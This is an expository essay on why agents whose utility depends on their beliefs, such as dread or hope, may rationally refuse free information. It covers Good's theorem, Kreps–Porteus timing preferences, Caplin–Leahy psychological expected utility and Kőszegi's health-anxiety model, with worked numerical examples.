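# Utility from beliefs and anticipation as a reason to avoid free information

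## Good's theorem of 1967 and the assumption it makes about beliefs

An agent that can learn something for free before it chooses can expect to do at least as well by learning it as by choosing straight away. This is a central result of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know every fact that bears on the outcome. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and philosophers usually call the result Good's theorem.

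People turn down free information that they could use, including medical results. Since about 2000, economists have built models in which such a refusal can be rational. The agent in these models has belief-based utility, which means it cares both about an outcome and about what it believes while waiting for it, for instance because it feels dread or hope. The models drop one assumption of Good's proof and can keep all the others.

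### States, acts and signals

Good worked in the framework of Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is a way the world might be that lies outside the agent's control. An act is something the agent can choose, and an act and a state together determine the outcome. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) gives the example of an afternoon walk, where rain is a state and getting wet is an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, so u(a, s) stands for the utility of act a in state s. The agent also assigns each state a probability, which measures its degree of belief in that state. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by their probabilities. In Savage's theory, a rational agent chooses an available act with the highest expected utility.

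An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives a piece of information, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. A signal is any source of information, described by how likely each of its messages is in each state. A Bayesian agent updates by conditionalization, which sets the posterior probability of a state equal to the prior probability that the state and the message occur together, divided by the prior probability of the message.

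Suppose a patient has a symptom with two possible causes, one benign and one serious, that she thinks are equally likely. With the right treatment, her health will be 100 if the cause is benign and 20 if it is serious. Each cause has its own treatment, and the wrong one lowers her health by 10 points. For now, her utility equals her health. She can take a free, perfectly accurate test before choosing a treatment.

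| | Cause is benign | Cause is serious | Expected health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as benign, untested | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Treat as serious, untested | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Take the test, then treat | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The value of information is the expected utility of observing a signal before acting, minus the expected utility of acting without it. For this patient, the test is worth 5 points. All of the gain comes from the half of cases in which she would otherwise have taken the wrong treatment, since the test itself does not change the disease.

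A less accurate test is worth less. Suppose the test identifies the true cause only 80 percent of the time, whichever cause it is. After a "serious" result she puts the probability of the serious cause at 0.8, and after a "benign" result at 0.2. She follows the result, gets the wrong treatment one time in five, and can expect 58.

### Why looking first cannot lower expected utility

Let q be the probability that the patient gives to the serious cause. Treating the cause as benign has an expected utility of 100 − 90q, and treating it as serious has an expected utility of 90 − 70q. Both are straight lines when plotted against q. She will choose whichever treatment is better at her current q, so her highest attainable expected utility, V(q), is the higher of the two lines at each point. The lines cross at q = 0.5, where V has a kink.

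A function with this shape is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that this holds for any number of acts and states, because expected utility for a fixed act is linear in the probabilities, and the maximum of any collection of linear functions is convex.

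The proof also uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's posteriors average to its prior. The posterior probability of a state after a message, multiplied by the probability of that message, is the probability that both occur. Summing over all messages gives the prior probability of the state. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it means that the patient cannot expect the test to bring bad news on balance. Her two possible posteriors after the 80 percent test, 0.8 and 0.2, are equally likely and average to her prior of 0.5.

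Acting without the signal yields V at the prior. Observing the signal first yields, in expectation, the average of V over the posteriors. Since the posteriors average to the prior and V is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least V at the prior. For the perfect test, the posteriors are 0 and 1, where V is 100 and 20. The average of these values is 60, compared with 55 at the kink.

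Good's own proof was slightly different. Without the signal, the agent must choose one act for every message it might have received. With the signal, it can choose the best act for each message, and this is at least as good because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government choosing tax rates to maximize total income. If the government can set different rates in each US state, it can do at least as well as with one set of rates for the whole country, because it can choose the best rates for each state and can still use the same rates everywhere if that is optimal.

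The gain is strictly positive when the agent gives some probability to a message after which the act it would otherwise have chosen is no longer among the best. Suppose the patient had started out 90 percent sure that the cause was serious. A "benign" result from the 80 percent test would lower that figure only to about 69 percent, so she would treat the cause as serious either way and the test would be worth nothing. Information that could change the agent's choice is called instrumental. Good's theorem implies only that the agent should be indifferent to non-instrumental information, which could not change its choice.

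The gain depends on how sharply V bends. Whitmeyer (2022) proved in *Making Information More Valuable* that a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable if and only if it makes the agent's payoff more convex as a function of its belief. If the wrong treatment lowered the payoff by 20 points instead of 10, the kink would be twice as sharp and the test would be worth 10 points.

Free information can still lead to a worse outcome. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so they would stay in. If they are correctly told that it is either sunny or windy, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and they go. If it is in fact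 windy, they get 6, when without the information they would have stayed in and got 8. Good's theorem is about expected utility before the message arrives, when the expected loss from being misled in this way never outweighs the expected gain from being helped.

### Earlier proofs, and the problem Good was solving

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, then a horse's chance of winning given only the name of its jockey is just as correct as its chance given everything known about the race. Good wrote his three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, to answer Ayer. He argued on practical grounds that an agent who acts on more evidence can expect to do better.

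Others made the argument before Good. Ramsey (1990) proved in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* that the best attainable expectation is convex in the probability, and concluded that free knowledge is worth acquiring. He wrote the note in the 1920s but never published it. Torsell identifies a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, who had probably read other unpublished work by Ramsey during a stay in Cambridge. Savage proved a version in his 1954 book.

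Economists usually cite the statistician David Blackwell, who in 1951 extended the idea from whether to get a signal to which signal to choose. He showed that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a noisy copy of the first. The 80 percent test is a noisy copy of the perfect test, so no patient with standard utility would prefer the less accurate one at the same price, whatever her treatments and their costs.

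### Ordinary risk aversion

Risk aversion might seem to explain why the patient would refuse the test, because the test looks like a gamble with a good and a bad result. Economists represent risk aversion by a utility function that is concave in the outcome, so that each further point of health adds less utility than the one before. If the patient's utility is the square root of her final health, a standard example, she values health of 100 at 10, 90 at about 9.49, 20 at about 4.47 and 10 at about 3.16.

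Without the test, she is no longer indifferent between the treatments. Treating the cause as benign has an expected utility of 6.58 and treating it as serious has one of 6.98, so she treats it as serious to guard against the worse case. With the test, her expected utility is 7.24. Her best choice without the test is as good to her as a certain health of about 48.7, and the test raises this to about 52.4. Risk aversion has changed which treatment she would choose without the test and how much the test is worth to her, but she still wants it.

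This is because the proof does not depend on the particular utility numbers. Taking square roots makes utility a curved function of health, but the expected utility of each treatment is still a straight line in q, and the higher of two straight lines is still convex. She also faces the gamble over her health whether or not she takes the test, and refusing the test would add the risk of the wrong treatment.

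### What the proof takes for granted

The signal must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it requires no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. The patient should refuse a test that lowers her health by more than 5 points. Looking at the signal must also leave the relevant facts unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

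The agent also has to update as a Bayesian and be certain in advance that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A patient in that position would take the wrong treatment every time and expect 50, so she should decline the information and stay at 55.

A subtler failure arises when observation is inexact. In a case that Ahmed and Salow take from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can only narrow its position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at an odd number, two of the three candidates are even, so the observer will favour a bet on "even", which loses. If it points at an even number, the observer will favour a bet on "odd", which also loses. Someone who foresees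 this should not look before betting. Good assumed that the agent learns which one of a set of mutually exclusive messages is true, but here the messages overlap. It is disputed whether perception ever works like this, but a patient who reads a printed test result can tell exactly what it says.

A further condition is dynamic consistency, which many economists call "time consistency". An agent is dynamically consistent if its choices after looking carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a short proof that any agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization is dynamically consistent. The expected utility of a plan is a sum with one part for each message, and each part depends only on what the plan prescribes after that message. The best plan therefore has the best act in every part. When a message arrives, conditionalization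 rescales the probabilities in that part without changing which act is best. The patient's best plan is to treat whatever the test finds, and she still wants to follow it once she has the result.

Agents without this property may have reason to avoid information. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. A less eccentric case comes from Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an agent may give bad outcomes extra weight beyond what the curve of its utility function implies. Ye describes such an agent choosing between two lotteries over three states with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The first lottery pays 2, 1 and 0, and the second pays −1, 4 and 0. The agent initially prefers the first. If it learned that the third state was false, it would switch to the second, and if it learned that the third state was true,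 it would get 0 either way. Learning whether the third state is true therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, which the agent now likes less, so it prefers not to find out. It refuses the information because it foresees a disagreement between its present and later preferences.

An agent can meet all these conditions and still have a reason to refuse, because the proof also assumes that utility, written u(a, s), depends only on the act and the state, and not on the message or the posterior it produces. Ye notes that defining utility in this way assumes that "one doesn't care about what one learns". For the patient, it means that a year spent believing she is probably seriously ill is worth as much as a year spent believing she is probably well, provided that her treatment and final health are the same.

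Good's theorem survives if dread counts as a cost, because a test that causes dread is then not free. Ye's definition of negligible cost excludes such a test, since it requires that neither performing an experiment nor its outcome affect the utility of anything that follows. Wheeler describes the same defence as part of Bayesian lore, according to which apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. But the theorem then offers little guidance to a patient who would feel dread, since she first has to work out how the news would affect her. Unlike a fee, which is the same whatever the result, the effect of a message on someone's feelings depends on the message and on what they believed beforehand, and it may be a benefit.

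If utility is u(a, s, q), and so depends on the belief q, the proof can fail because the expected utility of a fixed act need not be linear in q. The maximum over acts then need not be convex, and where it is concave, news that spreads out the agent's beliefs lowers its expected utility. The posteriors still average to the prior, so an agent can refuse information for this reason without expecting bad news. It may be a perfect Bayesian that would use the information well.

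## From preferences about timing to psychological expected utility, 1978 to 2001

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus published *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, which works out the utility function of someone who cares when uncertainty ends, even if they can do nothing with the answer. It was the first description of such an agent in economics, and it did not mention feelings. Other economists were meanwhile trying to include dread and hope in utility. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy combined the two lines of work in 2001.

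### Kreps and Porteus on early and late news

An ordinary lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A temporal lottery also specifies when the agent learns the result. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, describe a two-period version. The agent knows its consumption in period 1, and a coin flip determines its prospects for period 2. The flip takes place in period 1 under early resolution and in period 2 under late resolution. The probabilities of each level of consumption are the same either way, so standard expected utility theory does not distinguish between the two.

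Chew and Epstein's example is a doctoral student about to leave for a month's prepaid holiday in France. The examiners have graded the student's exams but have not announced the results, and the student can find out before leaving or after coming back. Chew and Epstein think a rational person might prefer either, or might not care.

A preference about when to learn something is different from wanting to plan. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, imagine an employee who may get a promotion and a large raise several years from now. If she can borrow, she has an ordinary reason to want to learn the decision today, because she could start spending. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, the news cannot change her spending, but in Kreps and Porteus's model she can still want it today.

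In their model, period-1 utility is a function of current consumption c and expected period-2 utility:

U1 = Φ(c, E[u2])

Φ rises with E[u2] but need not be linear. Since c is fixed below, Φ(x) is short for Φ(c, x). If the agent learns the result early, its expected period-2 utility moves up or down at once, and the value of the lottery is the average of Φ over the possible results. If the agent learns late, expected period-2 utility stays at its average throughout period 1, and the value is Φ of that average. By Jensen's inequality, an agent with a convex Φ prefers early resolution and one with a concave Φ prefers late resolution. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that a linear Φ yields standard expected utility.

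The patient's condition has two equally likely causes. We assume for now that the same treatment works for both, so no decision depends on the test. Her later health, which is also her u2, will be 100 or 20.

| Φ(x) | Test result now | Result later | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 60 | None |
| x² | 5,200 | 3,600 | Early |
| √x | 7.24 | 7.75 | Late |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each Φ has its own scale. Chew and Epstein measure the strength of a preference for early or late news in probabilities. The patient whose Φ is the square root is as happy with a 40 percent chance of the benign cause and late news as with a 50 percent chance and early news, so she would give up almost ten percentage points of probability to get the news late.

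She would also turn down a test whose result she could act on. In the original problem, with a separate treatment for each cause, the test raised her expected health from 55 to 60. Under this Φ, going untested is worth √55, or about 7.42. Taking the test gives her √100 or √20 with equal probability, which averages about 7.24.

A patient with ordinary risk aversion, whose utility was the square root of her final health, still wanted the test. She took the square root of each possible level of health and then averaged, whereas the Kreps–Porteus patient averages first and then takes the square root. A perfect test leaves nothing to average over, so both patients value it at 7.24. Without the test, the patient with ordinary risk aversion counts the chance of a very bad result at its full weight and gets only 6.98. That chance matters less to the Kreps–Porteus patient because she averages it with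 better outcomes before taking the square root, so she prefers to spend period 1 with middling prospects.

Kreps and Porteus assume dynamic consistency, so her refusal does not come from distrust of her later self. In Chew and Epstein's version of the axiom, an agent that would prefer prospect m to prospect m′ in period 2 must, in period 1, prefer a coin flip between m and some third prospect to the same flip between m′ and that third prospect. An agent that violated this would regret its choice whenever the coin gave it m′. Chew and Epstein also prove that a consistent agent must rank its later prospects by expected utility if it is indifferent to timing, an assumption that Kreps and Porteus drop.

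Economists have used the model mostly in finance and macroeconomics, in a special form developed by Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil. One problem there has been the size of the preference for early information that it implies. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that, in one well-known model of asset prices, consumers would give up about 30 percent of their lifetime consumption to have all their risk resolved early, even though they could not use the information. Kubler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40 percent of subjects did not care about timing.

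Kreps and Porteus also do not explain why anyone would have a curved Φ. Extending an idea that Kreps and Porteus published in 1979, Ergin and Sarver show that a preference for early resolution can always be interpreted as a wish to fit some unobserved action to the news. The employee who cannot borrow may still want to prepare herself mentally, or to buy furniture that suits her future income. As in Good's theorem, the maximum over a set of actions is convex, so a hidden action of this kind can never produce a concave Φ. The patient's preference not to know needs another explanation, and the obvious one is how she feels while she waits.

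### Fear, savouring and dread in the 1980s

The idea that people get pleasure and pain from anticipating the future is much older than these models. Jeremy Bentham counted it as part of utility in 1789, and the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons wrote of "anticipal pleasure" and "anticipal pain". Economists later dropped the subject, and when they returned to it in the 1980s, their models were largely unrelated to one another.

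George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, assumed that people have preferences over their own beliefs and some power to choose them. Their main example is a worker in a dangerous job who can escape fear by believing that the job is safe. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost him 1,000, and equipment that would prevent it later becomes available for 60. If he believes the true probability, he buys the equipment, because it prevents an expected loss of 100. If he has convinced himself that the probability is below 6 percent, he does not buy it and is 40 worse off on average. He is still better off overall for believing the job safe if this spared him more than 40 worth of fear before the equipment became available. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring safety equipment can make such workers better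 off.

The worker departs from Good's assumptions in two ways. His utility depends on his beliefs, and he is not a Bayesian, since he believes what the evidence does not support. We therefore cannot tell from his case whether belief-based utility alone would be enough to make someone avoid free information.

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, studied waiting rather than beliefs. He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid various events that were certain to happen after different delays. Standard theory assumes that people discount the future, and so want good things soon and bad things late. The students' answers roughly fit this assumption for sums of money, but not for a kiss from a film star of their choice or a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock. The table gives the average amount they would pay, as a share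 of what they would pay if the event were immediate.

| Delay | To obtain the kiss | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The students valued the kiss most when it was three days away, and they would pay almost twice as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid one now (1.78 times, with a standard error of about 0.49). Only 30 people answered, and the questions were hypothetical, so the exact numbers mean little. Loewenstein points out that earlier experiments with real shocks had also found a preference for getting them over with, even in rats. He also asked 37 people how much they would have to be paid immediately to clean 100 hamster cages. On average they wanted $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year, and only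 two people asked for less when the job was further off.

He called the pleasure of looking forward "savouring" and its unpleasant counterpart "dread". In his model, an event starts at time T, lasts for a time L, and gives utility at a constant rate U. At an earlier time t, anticipation gives utility at the rate

A(t) = (α/δ) · U · e^(−δ(T − t)) · (1 − e^(−δL))

Here α measures how vividly the person can imagine the event, and δ how fast the feeling fades with distance. Anticipation grows as the event approaches and is stronger for longer and better events, as Jevons had suggested. The person adds up utility from anticipation and from the event itself, discounting both at the ordinary rate r. Postponing a pleasure adds savouring but pushes the pleasure itself further off, and it is worth postponing at least a little when

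(α/δ) · (1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

For a very brief event this reduces to α > r. Suppose that, per week, r is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and α is 0.2. A momentary pleasure is then best delayed by about nine days. A pleasure lasting ten weeks is not worth delaying, because the left side of the full inequality is 0.40 and the right side is 0.63. This is why Loewenstein chose a kiss, which is short and easy to imagine. With the sign of U reversed, the same formula describes people who put off the dentist for as long as they can and then, once a reminder forces them to act, ask for the first free appointment.

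In Loewenstein's model, people know exactly what is coming, so they have no information to seek or avoid. The model explains why someone might choose a particular date for an outcome, but not why they would refuse a test.

Two years later, in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti let a player's payoff depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do. In one of their examples, a woman will send a man either flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising him. She prefers to send whichever gift he doesn't expect, so in the only equilibrium she chooses at random. No ordinary game captures this, because her payoff from sending flowers depends on what he expects. But payoffs in their framework depend only on the beliefs that players hold at the start, so it cannot represent the pleasure or fear caused by news that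 arrives during the game.

### Caplin and Leahy's model

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, combined uncertainty, Bayesian beliefs and feelings about the future in one model. They did this by defining the agent's preferences over lotteries whose prizes are states of mind, rather than the physical prizes, such as money or health, used in standard theory.

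The model starts from a temporal lottery of the Kreps–Porteus kind, in which something happens in period 1 and the agent faces a probability distribution over what will happen in period 2. A function converts these physical facts into states of mind. The state of mind in period 1, x1, depends on what happens in that period and on what the agent expects of period 2, so it can include anxiety, hope or suspense. The state of mind in period 2, x2, depends on what has happened by then. The pair (x1, x2) is the prize. The theory does not specify the function, so anyone who applies it has to say which features of the future make the agent anxious, and how much.

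Caplin and Leahy then assume that the agent ranks lotteries over these pairs in the way that expected utility theory requires. The central requirement is the substitution axiom. If the agent prefers H to J, it must also prefer a gamble that yields H with some probability and otherwise G to a gamble that yields J with the same probability and otherwise G. A further axiom, from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, makes the utilities of the two periods add up. It requires the agent to care about the probabilities of each period's states of mind taken separately, and not about which ones go together. The result is

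V1 = u1(x1) + E[u2(x2)]

The agent is already in the state of mind x1 but does not yet know how period 2 will turn out, so it takes an expectation only over x2.

If an agent chooses its acts to maximize u2, as Good's agent does, a free signal can raise the average of E[u2] but cannot lower it. The signal can move the average of u1 in either direction, because each message leads to a different posterior and so to a different state of mind. The value of information is the sum of the two changes, so it is negative when the loss in peace of mind, measured by u1, is larger than the gain from better decisions, measured by u2.

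The model also covers much of what Kreps and Porteus described. If the state of mind in period 1 depends only on expected later utility, m, then V1 is u1(m) + m. This is a function of expected period-2 utility, as in their formula, and it has the same curvature as u1. If u1 is concave, a fall in m hurts more than an equal rise pleases, and the agent prefers late resolution. But a state of mind may also depend on other features of the future, such as how spread out the possibilities are. Caplin and Leahy show that the agent may then be time-inconsistent, and illustrate this with a choice of holiday.

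In a later set of lecture slides, Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, gives a compact version that shows where the aversion to information comes from. An incurable disease will either strike ten years from now or not. The agent gives probability p to escaping it. The prize is the pair consisting of this belief and what eventually happens. Being healthy after having lived with belief p is worth αp + (1 − α), and being ill after having lived with it is worth βp. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, say how much it matters to have lived in hope when the truth turns out to be good or bad. Averaging over the two possible truths gives

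K(p) = p · [αp + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) · βp = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p

A signal that is equally likely to raise or lower p by d changes the average of K by (α − β)d². If α is greater than β, the agent wants the signal and prefers more accurate signals to less accurate ones. If β is greater, it wants no information. For example, if α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and the agent starts at p = 0.5, staying ignorant is worth 0.55. A perfect test leads to K(1) = 1 or K(0) = 0 with equal probability, so it is worth 0.50.

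Better information makes hope more common among people who will be healthy and less common among people who will be ill. Whether that is an improvement depends on which group benefits more from hope. Someone who thinks hope matters most to people who will be ill has a reason to avoid the information.

The example does not quite fit the formula for V1. If the utilities of the two periods add up, hope in period 1 must be worth the same whatever happens later, so α must equal β and the agent does not care about the signal. Caplin calls this the natural case. Aversion to information then has to come from the shape of u1. Caplin says of medical cases that people "can live with average beliefs, not with bad truths", which amounts to saying that u1 is concave in the belief. Anticipation alone is not enough to make anyone refuse information, because a person whose dread is proportional to the probability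 of illness should expect the good and bad news to cancel out.

### Pope's objection to the substitution axiom

The economist Robin Pope had argued in 1985 that the axioms of expected utility theory overlook the time before the agent learns the outcome. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed week in Rome to a guaranteed week in Oslo, largely because she would enjoy looking forward to it. If she could only have a 10 percent chance of either, she might choose Oslo, because months of hoping for Rome and probably not getting it would be miserable. This reversal violates the substitution axiom. Loewenstein had defended the axiom for uncertain prospects on the ground that only one of the possible outcomes happens, but a person has all of them in mind until she learns which one.

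Caplin and Leahy accept the example but apply the axiom to prizes described more fully. The axiom fails for physical prizes because "a week in Rome" leaves out the months before it. A week in Rome after months of happy expectation is a different prize from a week there after months of worry. Once the description of a prize includes the waiting, mixing that prize with others cannot change what the waiting was like. Caplin writes that the axiom is "as reasonable as ever" on this richer domain.

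The reply works, but it makes the axiom harder to test, because the axiom now covers lotteries that no Bayesian could face. In one of Caplin's examples, a person who believes state A is 50 percent likely has a 90 percent chance of ending in A and a 10 percent chance of ending in state B. Someone with accurate beliefs would think A 90 percent likely. Caplin treats preferences over such lotteries as a thought experiment in the spirit of Savage.

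Pope did not accept the repair, and in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, Pope and Selten (2010) argue that the substitution axiom still lacks an intuitive interpretation in Kreps and Porteus's theory. They extend the criticism to Caplin and Leahy. Their most precise argument begins with an outcome whose probability is close to 1. It should hardly matter when the agent learns about such an outcome, and in the limit it should not matter at all. If the utility of a prospect whose result arrives at time τ is the probability-weighted average of utilities u(x, τ), then it approaches u(x, τ) as the probability of x approaches 1, so u(x, τ) must be the same for every τ. Since this is true of every outcome, timing cannot matter for any prospect.

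The proof is correct, but it doesn't seem to apply to the recursive formula. As the probability of a good result approaches 1, the values that the patient with the square-root Φ places on early and late news both approach √100 = 10, yet she prefers late news at every probability between 0 and 1. The argument does not apply to her because the value she places on late news is a function of an average, not an average itself. The same is true of V1 when u1 is concave in the belief. Pope and Selten's complaint about Fishburn's axiom is more damaging.

 

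The simple sum in V1 depends on that axiom, which makes the agent indifferent between two gambles whenever each period's states of mind have the same probabilities in both. Suppose that in one gamble hope comes before success and worry before failure, while in the other hope comes before failure and worry before success. If each combination has a probability of one half, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two gambles. Many people would care which one they got, because disappointment is worse than a failure they saw coming. Pope and Selten say that the axiom is by no means obvious, and that Fishburn had already explained this.

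Caplin recalls in *Anticipatory Utility*, a short retrospective on his work, that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model a force such as fear, which affects choices only indirectly. He came to think that the same argument would also rule out utility and beliefs, which nobody observes directly either.

### The anxious investor

Caplin and Leahy applied their model to a puzzle in finance. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out that US stocks had returned about 7 percent a year after inflation over some ninety years, while safe short-term debt had returned less than 1 percent. Standard models with a plausible degree of risk aversion imply a much smaller gap. In Caplin and Leahy's model, an investor is anxious while she waits to learn what her portfolio will be worth, and this changes what she will pay for stocks and for safe debt.

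A small example shows the two effects. An investor consumes 1 today and owns one share, which will pay 1.3 or 0.9 next period with equal probability. Her utility from consumption in each period is the natural logarithm of the amount consumed, and she does not discount the future. Her anxiety today equals half the variance of her future consumption divided by its mean, so she worries more when the risk is larger and less when her expected consumption is higher. Asset prices must make her willing to keep her one share and buy no bonds.

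| | Without anxiety | With anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a bond that pays 1 | 0.940 | 0.957 |
| Safe return | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Price of a share | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Expected return on the share | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Premium on the share | 3.6 points | 7.5 points |

A bond still pays her 1 next period, but it now also makes her calmer today because her future consumption is more secure. She will therefore pay more for it, which lowers its return. An extra share makes her more anxious, so she will hold it only at a lower price, which raises its expected return. The equity premium roughly doubles, although she faces the same risk and values consumption exactly as before.

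Ordinary risk aversion also makes her dislike the chance of receiving only 0.9, but the whole loss of utility falls in the period when she consumes. Anxiety lowers her utility while she holds the share, even if the share does well. She would feel no anxiety if she learned the result as soon as she bought.

In the example, anxiety moves both returns in the right direction, but this does not show that anxiety explains the historical gap, because a large enough weight on anxiety would produce almost any premium. Testing the explanation would require an independent measure of how anxious investors are, and in his slides Caplin suggests self-reports and physiological data as possible sources. Ten years after the original paper, he still posed the link to the equity premium as a question.

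### A warning or music

The investor cannot do anything with early news about her share except feel better or worse. In 1972, the psychologists James Averill and Miriam Rosenn published an experiment in which people could act on the news. Subjects waiting for an electric shock could listen either to an audio channel that carried a warning signal before the shock or to one that played music. For some subjects, the warning came in time for them to escape the shock altogether, yet some of them still chose the music.

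In Caplin and Leahy's model, listening for the warning raises E[u2] because it prevents the pain, but it lowers u1 because the subject spends the wait on the alert. Those who chose the music behaved as if the loss in u1 outweighed the gain in E[u2]. Some of them may instead have chosen it because they liked music or doubted that they would react in time. But the signal was free and useful, so a subject who cared only about avoiding the shock would have had no reason to turn it down.

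## The patient who avoids the doctor, 2003 to 2018

Psychological expected utility allows an agent to refuse useful information but does not specify when this will happen. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, studied this question for a patient deciding whether to see a doctor. Medical researchers had found that many people decline free test results, and that many others wait months before showing a doctor a symptom they know to be suspicious. Kőszegi thought fear of bad news was a plausible explanation for both, and worked out what kinds of avoidance it can and cannot produce.

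### Fear of news against better treatment

In Kőszegi's model, the diagnosis s is the level of health the patient will reach if she gets the treatment that suits it. A treatment t that does not suit it lowers her health by a loss l(s, t). In period 1 she can learn s at no cost, and then she chooses a treatment. Her health arrives in period 2, but her utility depends on what she expects in period 1:

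u(E[s − l(s, t) | her information])

The patient has correct priors, updates as a Bayesian and maximizes the expectation of u, which rises with expected health. Kőszegi leaves out a separate utility from health in period 2 because adding it would only produce another function of expected health. Whatever she knows, the patient chooses the treatment with the highest expected health, since this also makes her feel best while she waits. Fear can therefore affect only whether she chooses to learn s.

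Let t* be the treatment she would choose without the diagnosis. She refuses to learn s when

u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)])

Both sides measure a loss relative to an imaginary case in which she is sure to get the right treatment but never hears the diagnosis. The left side is her loss from hearing the diagnosis, and the right side is her loss from risking the wrong treatment. If u is linear, the left side is zero and she wants to know. If u is concave, the left side is positive, and either side may be larger.

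The patient who turned down the useful test under the square-root Φ fits this model, with u as the square root of expected health. If she were sure of getting the right treatment without hearing the diagnosis, her expected health would be 60 and her utility 7.75. Hearing the diagnosis lowers her utility to 7.24, a loss of 0.51, and going untested lowers it to 7.42, a loss of 0.33. The value of information is therefore −0.18. The wrong treatment lowers her health by 10 points here, and she would take the test if it lowered her health by more than about 15.

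Kőszegi gives a reason to expect that u is often concave at the beliefs where people stop learning. Someone with many chances to learn about her health will keep learning as long as she likes news for its own sake, so when she stops, she has probably reached a point where she dislikes it.

### When fear does not keep her away

The patient will want to know her diagnosis, however much she fears bad news, if her expected health without it is lower than her health would be with the worst diagnosis and the right treatment. Suppose her health would be 60 or 50 with the right treatment, depending on the diagnosis, and 20 lower with the wrong treatment. If the two diagnoses are equally likely, she expects 45 without a test. With the serious diagnosis and the right treatment, she would be at 50, so even bad news would be a relief.

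In every other case, some concave u will make her refuse, and u need not be extreme. In the original problem, her expected health is 55 without the test, and the test would raise it to 100 or lower it to 20. Suppose each point of expected health is worth 1 to her above 55 and k below it. The test then gives her an even chance of gaining 45 or losing 35k, so she refuses if k is greater than about 1.3.

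She will also always want a diagnosis if doctors can completely cure every condition she might have. Kőszegi's example is diarrhoea, which is easy to cure whether it comes from food poisoning or a stomach virus. The patient still needs the diagnosis to get the right treatment, but one diagnosis is no worse news than another, so the left side of the inequality is zero.

Anxiety also cannot make Kőszegi's patient neglect a precaution that requires no new information, such as washing her hands or wearing a hard hat on a building site, because she can choose how much evidence to gather but not what to believe. The worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model went without safety equipment only because he could choose to believe that his job was safe.

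A less obvious result is about what Kőszegi calls "small news", news that cannot change the patient's beliefs very much. The next table keeps her average health with the right treatment at 60 and scales everything else down, first to a half and then to a quarter.

| Health with the right treatment | Cost of the wrong treatment | Loss from hearing the diagnosis | Loss from risking the wrong treatment | Untested | Tested |
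|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 20 | 10 | 0.510 | 0.330 | 7.42 | 7.24 |
| 80 or 40 | 5 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 7.58 | 7.63 |
| 70 or 50 | 2.5 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 7.66 | 7.72 |

She refuses the test in the first row and accepts it in the other two. Each time the stakes halve, the loss from risking the wrong treatment also roughly halves, but the loss from hearing the diagnosis falls to about a quarter. The second loss shrinks faster because a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, and on a straight line the good and bad news cancel out. Kőszegi proves that the patient will accept news that is small enough from any starting point except a kink in u, provided that the loss from a wrong treatment is at least proportional to its distance from the right one.

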